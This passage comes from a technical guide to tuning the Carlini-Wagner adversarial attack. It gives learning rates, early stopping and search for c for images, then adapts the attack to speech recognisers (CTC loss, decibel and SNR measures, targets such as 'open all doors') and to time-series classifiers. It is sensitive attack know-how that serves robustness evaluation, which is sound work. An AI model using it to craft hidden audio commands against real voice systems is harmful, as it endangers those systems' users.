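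Library defaults lie between these values. Baidu's Perceptron benchmark (Baidu, 2019), MindSpore and *attack cw*, a program for the L-infinity version, all use a learning rate of 0.005. AdverTorch, a PyTorch library, keeps Carlini's values. The last column of the table multiplies the learning rate by the number of steps, which approximately limits how far w can move at each c.

| Source | Data | Rate | Steps per c | Starting c | Travel limit |
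|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | default | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| AdverTorch | default | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Baidu | default | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| MindSpore | default | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| *attack cw* | default, L-infinity | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Torchattacks | default | 0.01 | 50 | 1 (fixed) | 0.5 |
| Xu | MNIST | 0.01 | 1,000 | – | 10 |
| Xu | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 0.001 | 1,000 | – | 1 |
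| Vacanti and Van Looveren | MNIST | 0.1 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Vacanti and Van Looveren | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Grindstaff and colleagues | MNIST | 0.1 | – | 0.001 | – |

The three programs that use 0.005 also have the same values for the other settings, but this is weak evidence that the values are good. According to its code, *attack cw* derives from an early version of Foolbox, another attack library, and the values in the other two programs may come from the same source.

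Xu's learning rates differ from Vacanti and Van Looveren's by a factor of ten on each dataset, but both sources use a rate ten times higher for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. The limits above may explain the higher MNIST rate. Black background pixels have to move far during optimization, and MNIST perturbations are large, so coarse steps do less harm. CIFAR-10 photographs have more inputs, fewer saturated pixels and much smaller perturbations, which favor a lower rate.

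A high success rate doesn't show that such settings are well tuned. Vacanti and Van Looveren's attack cut their MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.28% to 0.58% and that of the weaker of their two CIFAR-10 classifiers from 80.24% to 0.01%. That is enough for testing a detector, because the examples have to fool the classifier but need not be the closest possible. The MNIST settings would be a poor choice for measuring the smallest distance at which an example fools the classifier. If the search starts at c = 100 and halves c after each success, it only reaches about 1.6 by the seventh run, which is above the useful range Carlini and Wagner found on their own MNIST network.

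Grindstaff and colleagues' results suggest how far a single run at a learning rate of 0.1 can fall short. On an ordinary LeNet5 network, one run per image succeeded 97% of the time with a mean L2 distance of 2.08. Starting from ten random points near the image and keeping the best result raised success to 100% and reduced the mean to 0.94. On a modified LeNet5, the mean fell from 1.63 to 1.25. Both reductions are larger than the average of 12% in Carlini and Wagner's earlier draft. The restarts may have helped by escaping local minima, but a high learning rate or runs that ended too early could also leave this much room for improvement.

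The Carlini-Wagner attack's long runs are due more to the attack itself than to the problem it solves. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports that a different L2 attack achieves comparable distances with about a hundredth of the iterations.

### Early stopping

Most of the 10,000 steps are unnecessary for most inputs, so many programs can end a run early. Carlini's program has an option to check the objective after each tenth of the run and move on to the next c if the objective hasn't fallen by at least 0.01% since the previous check. This option is off in the copy that accompanies EAD and on by default in AdverTorch and Baidu's code. Grindstaff and colleagues check every ten steps.

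Each check compares the objective at two individual steps. At a high learning rate the objective fluctuates, so a check can fall on a temporary rise and end a run that was still improving on average. Frequent checks make this more likely. When a check triggers a stop, Carlini's program ends the run for the whole batch, as Torchattacks does.

Saturated pixels can also trigger the rule. Suppose every pixel of an image is black or white, the gap is 2 logits and the pixels start where Carlini's program puts them. In the linear example, 100 steps at a rate of 0.005 narrow the gap by at most 0.00005 logits, or about 0.002%. A check at that point would end the run as stalled, even though every pixel was moving towards the steeper part of the curve, where each step would change it more. MNIST digits have grey edges, which usually lower the loss sooner, but scanned documents and other two-tone images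 come close to this case.

Carlini's version of the rule can also end a run after the first step when c is high, because it makes its first comparison then, against a fixed value of one million. If c is 100,000 and the gap is 10 logits, the objective is already one million, so the run ends and counts as a failure. The search then multiplies c by 10, which makes the problem worse. In a batch of 100 images with a gap of 1 logit each, the same thing happens at c = 10,000. Baidu's code avoids this by starting the comparison from infinity.

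A user can check whether early stopping ends runs too soon by turning it off for a small sample of inputs and seeing whether distances fall or more attacks succeed.

### Resetting Adam for each c

Baidu's code resets Adam's state each time it tries a new c, as Carlini's does. Without the reset, Adam would scale its steps by gradients from the previous c, and its running average of squared gradients would take about a thousand steps to adapt.

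If the margin loss dominates the gradient and c rises tenfold, the gradients also grow tenfold, but Adam's denominator still reflects the old ones. Over the first twenty steps or so, the step size would climb to about five times the learning rate. If c fell tenfold instead, the steps would soon shrink to about a tenth of the learning rate and stay small for hundreds of steps. The result at one c would then depend on the values the search had tried earlier.

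Because of the reset, every run starts again from the original image, so a black pixel needs its 530 steps at each c. Nine runs of 100 steps therefore can't move a pixel as far as one run of 900, and the figure to compare with the travel limit is the number of steps per c, not the total.

### A tuning procedure

No published learning rate is safe to copy to a new network or dataset, but a small sweep takes little compute. Testing one rate on 100 inputs, with nine values of c and 1,000 steps per value, requires 900,000 gradient computations. Testing three rates requires 2.7 million, which is 3% of the number needed for a full evaluation of 1,000 inputs at Carlini's defaults.

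1. Draw about 100 inputs that the network classifies correctly. Fix κ, the rule for choosing targets and the search for c, and turn early stopping off.
2. Run the attack with 1,000 steps per c at rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. For each rate, record the success rate and the median distortion, counting a failure as an infinite distance.
3. Discard any rate that leaves failures when another rate succeeds on every input. Among the rest, keep the one with the lowest median. If it lies at the end of the range, extend the sweep by another factor of ten.
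4. Double the number of steps and repeat until the median falls by less than about 1%.
5. Try the next lower rate again with the longer run, because a small rate benefits most from extra steps. Keep the setting with the lowest median distortion at full success.

Counting the distortion of a failed attack as infinite prevents a setting from looking good because it fails on the difficult inputs. If no learning rate succeeds on every input, the cause may be c, and its search range needs checking before the learning rate does. The closest adversarial example found for each input is worth keeping, even if it came from a setting that did worse overall.

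Recording the step at which each run found its closest example also helps. If that step is usually in the last tenth of the run, the attack was still improving and needs more steps or a higher rate. If it is usually among the first few, the input probably crossed the boundary in one large move and never came back to a closer point, so the rate is too high.

The sweep's starting range is for attacks that use the tanh change of variables, which makes the learning rate independent of the input's units. If a program adjusts δ directly, its steps are in those units, so an image on the 0-to-255 scale needs a rate 255 times as large as the same image on the 0-to-1 scale. This is part of the reason that rates for sound and sensor data differ from rates for images.

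## Adapting the attack to audio

Attacks on audio need different settings because the inputs are in different units, and attacks on speech recognition also need a different loss. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made DeepSpeech, an open-source speech-to-text network, transcribe ordinary recordings as phrases they chose. They ran Adam for up to 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 10, a thousand times the default in Carlini's image-attack program.

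### Learning rate and c in audio units

Digital audio is a list of samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Carlini and Wagner keep samples in range by clipping the perturbation rather than using the tanh change of variables. The learning rate is therefore in the same units as the samples, and a typical Adam step changes a sample by no more than that rate.

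Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged −31 decibels (dB) relative to the clip. For a clip whose loudest sample is 10,000, that means a largest change of about 282 units. At the learning rate of 0.01 used for images, 5,000 steps can move a sample by only 50 units, or −46 dB. Nearly all the perturbations they found were louder than that, so the attack would fail on almost every clip at any value of c. At a rate of 10, the same number of steps can move a sample by 50,000 units, which is more than the distance from silence to the loudest possible sample.

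Many programs divide the samples by 32,768 so that they lie between −1 and 1. A learning rate of 0.01 is far too large on that scale. For a clip that peaks at 0.3, about as loud as the one above, the first step of 0.01 would already be at −29.5 dB, louder than the average finished perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's rate of 10 corresponds to about 0.0003 on this scale.

With tanh, the learning rate doesn't depend on the audio's units, but 0.01 may still be a poor choice. Silence is in the middle of the audio range, at w = 0, where the tanh curve is steepest, so a step of 0.01 in w moves a quiet sample by about 0.01 on the scaled range, or 328 units in 16-bit audio. Few samples sit at the ends of the range unless the recording is distorted, so audio mostly avoids the slow start that black pixels have.

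The threshold for c grows with the square of the input scale. Going from the scaled range to 16-bit samples multiplies the threshold by about 1.07 billion, so 0.25 becomes about 2.7 × 10⁸. The nine-run image search starts at 0.001 and stops at 100,000, so it would report a failure. If it continued, it would first succeed in its thirteenth run.

The easiest remedy is to run the attack on samples divided by 32,768 and multiply them by 32,768 just before the model. The usual values of c then apply again, and only the learning rate needs retuning. Rounding the result to whole sample values matters much less than for images, because an error of half a unit is 86 dB below the peak of a clip that peaks at 10,000.

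### Measuring distortion in decibels

Carlini and Wagner compare the largest change to any sample with the largest sample in the clip, on a logarithmic scale:

$$dB_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i|-20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

Carlini and Wagner's printed decibel formula omits the absolute values, which are needed because negative samples have no real logarithm. A quiet perturbation has a negative decibel value. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, and 6 dB is about a factor of two. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

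This measure is the L-infinity distance relative to the clip's peak, so a single sample can change it. If someone bumps the microphone and raises the peak from 10,000 to 30,000, the same perturbation scores 9.5 dB better without sounding any quieter. The measure also doesn't account for where the noise falls, even though a change of 282 units may be inaudible under a loud vowel and obvious in a pause.

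Most later work uses the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the whole clip with that of the whole perturbation. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, define it as

$$SNR=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The L2 norms of steady noise and speech both grow with the length of the clip, so the SNR allows comparisons between clips of different lengths.

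Perturbations with the same peak measure can have very different SNRs. For example, a clip might have a peak of 10,000 and a root-mean-square level of 1,000, and the perturbation a peak of 282. The peak measure is then −31 dB. If the perturbation's root-mean-square level is 100, the SNR is 20 dB, but if nearly every sample changes by the full 282, the SNR is only 11 dB.

Olivier and Raj describe the 2018 results as SNRs between 30 and 40 dB, which treats the peak figures as energy ratios. Their own attack on an undefended DeepSpeech2 network needed an SNR of 27 dB. Because the two measures differ, comparing this value with the 2018 figures is a poor way to judge which network is more robust.

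### The loss for speech-to-text

An image classifier gives one score per class, but a speech recogniser that did the same would need a class for every possible phrase. DeepSpeech instead cuts the audio into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, a decoder first merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks. The sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb" because the blanks stop the two b's from merging.

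Many sequences, called alignments, give the same phrase. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss adds up their probabilities and takes the negative logarithm. As an example, take three frames and the target "no":

| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce "no":

| Alignment | Probability |
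|---|---|
| n, n, o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| n, o, o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| blank, n, o | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| n, blank, o | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| n, o, blank | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |

The alignment probabilities add up to 0.519, so the loss is −ln 0.519, or about 0.66. A real clip has far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently. The loss has a gradient with respect to every frame, and Carlini and Wagner backpropagate it through the network and the frequency analysis before it to the raw samples.

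Like cross-entropy on images, CTC loss keeps falling after the attack has succeeded. In the example, the most likely symbols in each frame are already n, blank, o, which decode to "no", but the loss is still 0.66, so the optimiser would keep adding distortion to lower it. For one real clip, Carlini and Wagner found that the transcription was correct once the loss fell below 10. At a loss of 10, the phrase has a probability of only about 0.005%, but the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other phrases. No fixed loss value marks success, so a program has to check for it by decoding the audio.

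### The shrinking loudness limit

Minimising the peak distortion directly makes the search oscillate, as it does for the L-infinity distance on images. Carlini and Wagner again use a limit τ that they lower after each success:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\text{CTC}(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad dB_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

For a clip that peaks at 10,000, a limit of −31 dB means that no sample may change by more than 282 units.

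The limit makes c less important than it is for images. Even if c is so large that the squared distance hardly matters, the falling limit still forces the perturbation to become quieter. Carlini and Wagner don't give a value for c.

The attacker must also choose how fast to lower the limit. *FAAG* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) checks every 100 steps and multiplies the limit by 0.8 if the attack has succeeded. If that factor applies to the amplitude, each cut lowers the limit by 1.9 dB. A run of 1,000 steps then allows at most ten cuts, or 19 dB in total. Starting from 2,000 units on the example clip (−14 dB), the limit could fall no lower than about −33 dB. The distance term might shrink the perturbation further, but otherwise the reported distortion would depend on the schedule as much as on the network.

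### The 2018 results

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and gave each one ten random target phrases. They left out targets that a clip could not theoretically produce. An attack counted as a success only if the transcription matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −45 to −15 dB, which is 56 to 1,778 units for a clip that peaks at 10,000.

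Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB to the distortion, while longer clips were easier to attack. Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics card, but generating ten at once reduced the time to a few minutes each.

The distortion depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as nothing | below −45 dB |
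| Replace one phrase with another | −31 dB on average |
| Make classical music transcribe as speech | −20 dB on average |
| Produce 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB on average |

The music clips also needed 20,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner suggest that silencing unwanted sounds is easier than creating new ones. This would explain why longer clips are easier to attack, since they contain more sounds that the attack can keep or suppress to form the target.

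The linear model used earlier to estimate c and κ is less reliable for audio. Carlini and Wagner measured the loss while moving from a clip in the fast gradient sign direction, and compared it with the loss while moving toward a known adversarial example. The loss fell faster at first in the gradient direction, but levelled off well short of success. They attribute this to the frequency analysis and the many recurrent steps in the network. The single-step method could still cause untargeted errors, but these are of little use in speech, where misspelling one word counts as success.

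### A margin loss for each frame

A second stage uses the margin loss again. It starts from the adversarial clip produced by the CTC stage, takes the most likely symbol in each frame, and fixes that alignment as the target. Each frame is then an ordinary classification problem with a known target symbol, and the attack sums one margin loss per frame.

The published formula for this loss appears to have its sign reversed. It takes the target's score minus the highest other score and puts the floor at zero, so it is zero while the attack is failing and positive once it has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner's explanation says the opposite, that the loss should stop falling once the target is ahead. The formula that fits their explanation is

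$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{s\ne\pi_i} y^i_s-y^i_{\pi_i},\;0\Big)$$

where πᵢ is the target symbol for frame i and y holds the frame's scores. This is the image loss at κ = 0. Their formula for targeting silence has the same reversal. The notation also suggests that y holds probabilities, although they later call the loss "logit-based". Logits are the safer choice, given how often the probability margin failed on images.

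Each frame also gets its own constant cᵢ. A single c for the whole phrase would have to be large enough for the hardest character, which is more than the easy ones need. Carlini and Wagner don't describe how they set the individual constants. The natural extension of the image search would raise cᵢ for frames that still have the wrong symbol and lower it for the others.

The second stage reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, a factor of 2.2 in amplitude. Only part of that gain is due to the margin loss, because the second stage also adds the separate constants and benefits from extra optimisation by starting from a finished solution.

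The quieter examples also work only against a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame. Many recognisers use beam search, which compares candidate phrases by their total probability. Against a beam-search decoder, the transcriptions were often close to the target but not exact. The attack therefore has to use the same decoder as the system it is testing, and a figure of −38 dB for a greedy decoder is not comparable with a figure for beam search.

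### Confidence and noise

CTC loss has no κ, but the frame-by-frame margin loss can include one, which requires the target symbol in each frame to lead by κ. A phrase needs more protection against noise than a single label, because one changed frame can alter it. If noise changed each of 150 frames independently with a probability of 1%, at least one would change 78% of the time. Some changes would be harmless, such as a repeated letter turning into a blank.

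Carlini and Wagner found that random noise easily destroyed their ordinary adversarial examples, even when it was too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech. To make examples that survived noise at −30 dB, they combined a high-confidence attack with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random versions of the noise. This raised the distortion by about 10 dB, or a factor of 3.2. Because they used both methods together, the result does not show how much distortion the confidence parameter κ adds on its own.

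Making the adversarial examples survive MP3 compression required about 15 dB more distortion. None of the examples in the 2018 paper worked after they were played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

High-confidence attacks on images transfer well between networks, but speech attacks have mostly failed to transfer. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) measured transfer by word error rate, the number of word changes needed to reach the target divided by the target's length, so 0% would be perfect transfer. The rate was at least 85% between ordinary recognisers, even when they shared some weights. It fell to 48% and 61% between two versions of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled speech before training on transcripts. They did not vary κ, so a more confident attack might transfer better.

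### Later tests on other speech recognisers

The 100% success rate has not held in every later test. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the same learning rate of 10 and the same limit of 5,000 steps on 900 Common Voice clips, with one fixed target for each clip length:

| Clip length | Target | Success |
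|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | "open all doors" | 71% |
| 3–4 seconds | "switch off internet connection" | 91% |
| 6–7 seconds | a 14-word restaurant request | 94% |

They explain the failures by saying that they did not check whether the targets were theoretically reachable. If "reachable" means that the clip has enough frames for the target, this doesn't explain the failures, because all three clips had enough. "Open all doors" has 14 characters, including spaces, and needs two blanks to separate its double letters. That makes 16 frames, and even a one-second clip has about 50. The other two targets need about 32 and 85 frames, and their clips have at least 150 and 300. The failures more likely come from the search, for instance from too few steps, a poorly chosen c or a starting limit that was too low for the short clips.

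Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) report a case closer to the frame limit in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*. They failed to make a recording of "Poor Alice" transcribe as "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm". That target needs 40 frames, or 0.8 seconds, which is most of the time needed to say two words.

Markert and colleagues used only 1,000 steps to attack an English and a German version of DeepSpeech, with 40 clips in each of four main experiments. Every attack in these experiments succeeded except one in each language, both in the experiment where the target was 50% longer than the original. Attacks on the German network needed fewer steps in all four experiments, so a number of steps that is enough for one network may be too low for another with the same design.

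Olivier and Raj's 2022 study covers a wider range of designs. They ran up to 5,000 steps on 100 clips for each of seven recognisers. Some were LSTMs, which process the audio in order and carry a memory forward, and others were transformers, which compare all parts of the clip at once.

| Recogniser | Success | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
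| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 100% | 32–35 dB |

The attack's settings may explain why LSTMs seem much more robust in these results. Olivier and Raj kept each attack's settings the same for every network, and the Carlini-Wagner settings may have suited the transformers better. When they used PGD, the transformers were harder to attack than the LSTMs. Carlini and Wagner also had complete success attacking DeepSpeech, which is built from LSTMs. An evaluator would need to retune the attack on the LSTMs before treating 66% as a property of the network.

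Olivier and Raj (2021) argued that the attack always succeeds with good settings because it has no limit on distortion, so the useful measure is how much noise it needs. Against their undefended network, the attack succeeded at an SNR of 27 dB. It had to lower the SNR to 16 dB against MP3 compression, and to between 14 and 5 dB against their own defence, which adds random noise to the input and combines several transcriptions. The attack averaged its gradients over 16 noisy passes, so the randomness alone did not block it. They also estimated that people would struggle to hear a perturbation above an SNR of about 20 to 25 dB, so the defence forced the attack to add audible noise.

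All the recognisers in these tests date from 2022 or earlier, so the results give no direct evidence about the settings that current speech models need.

### Speaker recognition and other classifiers

Classifiers that identify a speaker from a fixed list, or label sound events or musical genres, have one score per class, so the attack can use the original margin loss without CTC or alignments. The input is still audio, so the learning rate and c must be rescaled in the same way.

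In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) ran untargeted attacks on networks that distinguish between 40 speakers, using 1,283 test recordings scaled to between −1 and 1. They set κ to 0 and the learning rate to 0.001, and allowed at most 10 steps for each c. The paper gives the maximum number of changes to c as 5 in one passage and 10 in another.

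If the attack used Adam, ten steps of 0.001 could move a sample by at most 0.01. That is 328 units in 16-bit audio, compared with 50,000 for the speech attack. Joshi and colleagues mention only gradient descent, not Adam. Plain gradient descent would have no such limit, but ten steps of it would be even less likely to find the closest adversarial example.

The budget was enough for the five undefended networks, whose accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 0% and 1.9%. It was not enough for stronger systems. The table compares the percentage of recordings that each system still classified correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack and under iterative gradient sign, which allows every sample to change by up to a fixed amount:

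| System | Carlini-Wagner | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (ThinResNet34) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Three networks combined | 49.1 | 66.4 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Random noise added as a defence | 96.9 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
| Random noise and resynthesised speech | 92.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 | 3.1 |

For the three combined networks, iterative gradient sign fooled the system on every recording when samples could change by up to 0.1, so an adversarial example exists for every recording. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on distortion, so these examples were available to it, but its search found none for 49.1% of the recordings.

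In every row, the Carlini-Wagner result is close to or between the results for changes of 0.001 and 0.01, as expected from an attack that can change each sample by at most 0.01. Joshi and colleagues report an improvement of more than 90 percentage points against the Carlini-Wagner attack for their best defence. The results at 0.001 and 0.01 confirm that the improvement is real for small perturbations, but the Carlini-Wagner result adds no evidence about larger ones, where the defence mostly fails.

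Speaker networks can also have an unusual logit scale. Joshi and colleagues trained theirs with a loss that normally computes each logit as 30 times a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. The lead therefore cannot exceed 60, and every attack with κ above 60 would fail. If a program returned the plain cosines instead, the lead could not exceed 2, and the threshold for c at κ = 0 would be 30 times as high.

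Speaker verification involves deciding only whether two recordings come from the same person, so the network returns a single score. Hyperion, whose author Villalba also worked on the speaker study, therefore compares the score with zero instead of with another class's score. With κ = 2, for example, an attack that aims for "same person" has to raise the score to at least 2. The program also has an option to use SNR, but its default learning rate, number of steps and starting c are the same as in Carlini's image program.

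### Starting values for a new audio model

The table puts the published learning rates on the same scale to show how much they differ. The last two columns are calculated. The first-step column assumes a clip that peaks at 0.3. The travel limit is the learning rate times the number of steps, where 1 is the distance from silence to the loudest possible sample.

| Source | Rate as published | Rate on the ±1 scale | Steps | First step | Travel limit |
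|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 0.0003 | 5,000 | −60 dB | 1.5 |
| Markert and colleagues | 10 | 0.0003 | 1,000 | −60 dB | 0.3 |
| Miao and colleagues | 100 | 0.003 | 1,000 | −40 dB | 3 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | −50 dB | 0.01 |
| Hyperion default | 0.01 | 0.01 (with tanh) | 10,000 | −30 dB | 100 (in w) |

None of these studies changed only the learning rate on a fixed set of clips, so they don't show which rate is best. Miao and colleagues come closest, but by accident. They cite the 2018 attack as the source for a rate of 100, although elsewhere they correctly give its rate as 10. They also perturbed only the beginning of each clip, which cut the running time by about 60%, so their results don't depend on the learning rate alone.

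Their success rates should also be read carefully, because they measure correct characters instead of correct phrases. The full-clip attack scored 89% for the target "call john smith", so on average one or two of its 15 characters were wrong. A voice assistant might not act on such a phrase, and under Carlini and Wagner's rule any inexact transcription is a failure.

The tuning procedure for images also works for audio, with these changes:

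1. Scale the samples to between −1 and 1 and try rates of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. Use at least 1,000 steps for each c.
2. For speech-to-text, keep the starting loudness limit and the schedule for lowering it fixed while comparing rates. Then double the number of steps, to check that the schedule isn't what stops the distortion from falling.
3. Record the first successful step and the step that gave the quietest example, as Markert and colleagues did.
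4. Report results separately for short and long clips, and count only exact transcriptions from the decoder that the system really uses.
5. Give both the peak distortion and the SNR, since neither can be worked out from the other.

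## Adapting the attack to time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltages in an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the hourly load on a power grid. The attack can treat a series as an image one pixel high, but series often lack the fixed valid range and single unit that pixels have. Many sensor readings have no obvious upper limit, and a series may combine temperature and pressure, which have no common unit. Researchers also roughly agree on how to measure the distance between two images, but they have no such agreement for time series, and a change that nobody would notice in a photograph can be obvious in a plotted curve.

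### Bounds for data without natural bounds

Most time series classifiers take z-normalised data, which has been shifted and scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, standardised their data because time series have no box constraint. They justified their limit of 0.1 on each change by the standardised scale, on which 0.1 is a tenth of an SD.

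Z-normalised values have no natural minimum or maximum, but the tanh change of variables needs both. An evaluator who wants to use it has to invent a box. For a box of width R with its lower edge at a, each value becomes

$$x'=a+\tfrac{R}{2}\,(\tanh(w)+1)$$

The slope in the middle of the box is R/2, so Adam's first step moves a mid-range value by R/2 times the learning rate. With a box from −5 to 5 and a rate of 0.01, this step is 0.05 SD, half the limit Tariq and colleagues allowed. The same rate moves a mid-grey pixel by only 0.005. Values near the edge of the box move less. At 4 SD the slope is 36% of its maximum, so the peak of a heartbeat would move by 0.018 SD, compared with 0.05 SD for the flat stretches between beats.

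A box that is too narrow cannot represent the original series. If the box runs from −3 to 3 and the series has a spike at 4, the inverse tanh of 4/3 is undefined. When each series is normalised separately, no value can exceed √(n − 1) in absolute value, where n is the length of the series. A box that extends this far in both directions is always wide enough, but it makes the steps larger. For a series of 401 values, the box runs from −20 to 20, and the first step at a learning rate of 0.01 grows to 0.2 SD.

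Library defaults can cause a worse error. CleverHans' *attacks module* lists a default box from 0 to 1 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a learning rate of 0.005, 1,000 steps and a starting c of 0.01. About half the values in a z-normalised series are negative and fall outside this box. If a program clips the series to the box before the attack starts, it flattens the lower half of the curve. For normally distributed values, this clipping alone causes a root-mean-square change of 0.76 SD.

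An invented box can also change the c an attack needs in a program that, like Perceptron, scales the squared distance by the input range. If the program divides by the square of the box's width, widening the box from 10 to 20 reduces both the distance term and the smallest working c to a quarter, even though the network and the series have not changed.

Optimising δ directly, without tanh, is simpler. Each step is then about 0.01 SD at a learning rate of 0.01, wherever the value lies, and there is no box to choose. If a sensor has physical limits, the program can clip values to them. For example, relative humidity runs from 0 to 100%, so a channel with a mean of 60% and an SD of 10% has bounds at −6 and +4 SD.

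### The learning rate on standardised and raw readings

Without tanh, the learning rate is in the units of the data. On z-normalised data, 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 can move a value by 10 SD, far more than any sensible attack needs. The first step changes all n values by about 0.01, which gives an L2 distance of about 0.01√n, or 0.05 for a series of 24 values and 0.32 for one of 1,000. A rate of 0.01 is therefore a reasonable first guess, though it may be too coarse for long series that need only a small perturbation.

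The same rate can be far too small for raw readings. Suppose a meter records power in watts, with a mean of 5,000 and an SD of 1,000. At a rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps move a reading by at most 10 watts, or 0.01 SD, so a change of 0.1 SD would take at least 10,000 steps. A rate of 0.01 on the normalised scale corresponds to 10 watts on the raw scale. The smallest working c also grows, as it does with 16-bit audio. Here it rises from 0.25 to 250,000, which is too large for Carlini's nine-run search to reach.

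Normalising the data first fixes both problems, but it can introduce another if the deployed system normalises each incoming series itself. An attack might add 0.2 to every normalised value, and the system would then subtract that shift. The attack should therefore treat the normalisation as the first layer of the network and compute gradients through it. An evaluator can still express the perturbation in SDs, then multiply it by the original SD before adding it to the raw readings.

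### Channels with different units

A multivariate series records several sensors at once. Tariq and colleagues used anomaly detection datasets with 4 to 55 channels. If the attack runs on raw readings, it has to use the same learning rate and distance measure for every channel.

Suppose a boiler has a temperature channel (SD 5 °C) and a pressure channel (SD 500 pascals). At a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps can move the temperature by 10 °C, or 2 SD, but the pressure by only 10 pascals, or 0.02 SD. The distance term makes the imbalance worse. A change of 0.1 SD adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the temperature and 50² = 2,500 if it is in the pressure, so the attack would barely change the pressure. If the operator recorded pressure in kilopascals, the same pressure change would add only 0.0025, and the attack would mostly change the pressure. The measured robustness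 would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

Giving each channel its own scale solves this. With s_j as the SD of channel j over the training data, the program optimises δ in SDs and adds

$$x'_{j,i}=x_{j,i}+s_j\,\delta_{j,i}$$

where i is the time step. The learning rate and the distance now mean the same thing in every channel. Some channels need extra care:

- An on/off signal cannot change by a tenth of an SD, so the attack should leave it fixed.
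- A channel that hardly varies may have an SD smaller than the sensor's resolution. If its SD is 0.02 °C and the sensor records to 0.1 °C, rounding removes any small perturbation. The program should round before it checks for success.

Changes of the same number of standard deviations (SDs) are not always equally plausible across sensors. A change of 0.1 SD could be hidden by one sensor's noise and stand out in another that is very steady from moment to moment but drifts over the day. Each sensor's noise level may be a better unit than its SD for judging whether an operator would notice a change.

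### Distances for smooth signals

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) compares perturbing a time series to perturbing a single row or column of pixels in an image. Someone looking at a plotted series sees only that row or column, so the changes stand out. The fast gradient sign method is an extreme case because it moves every value up or down by the same amount, which adds something close to a square wave.

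The L2 distance does not prevent jagged perturbations, because it ignores the order of the values. In a 100-value series, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 adds a sawtooth to the curve, but it has the same L2 distance, 1.0, as a single slow wave with a peak of 0.14. The L-infinity distance is lower for the sawtooth (0.1) than for the wave (0.14).

A smoothness term penalises the difference between neighbouring changes:

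$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\lambda\sum_i(\delta_{i+1}-\delta_i)^2$$

The sum is 3.96 for the sawtooth and about 0.004 for the slow wave, so even a small λ steers the attack toward the wave. But networks often react strongly to jagged changes, so an attack that avoids them will usually need a larger L2 distance. The smallest c that works also rises, so each λ needs a new search for c. *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that smooth perturbations are harder to detect by eye than the sawteeth and spikes that earlier attacks left in the series.

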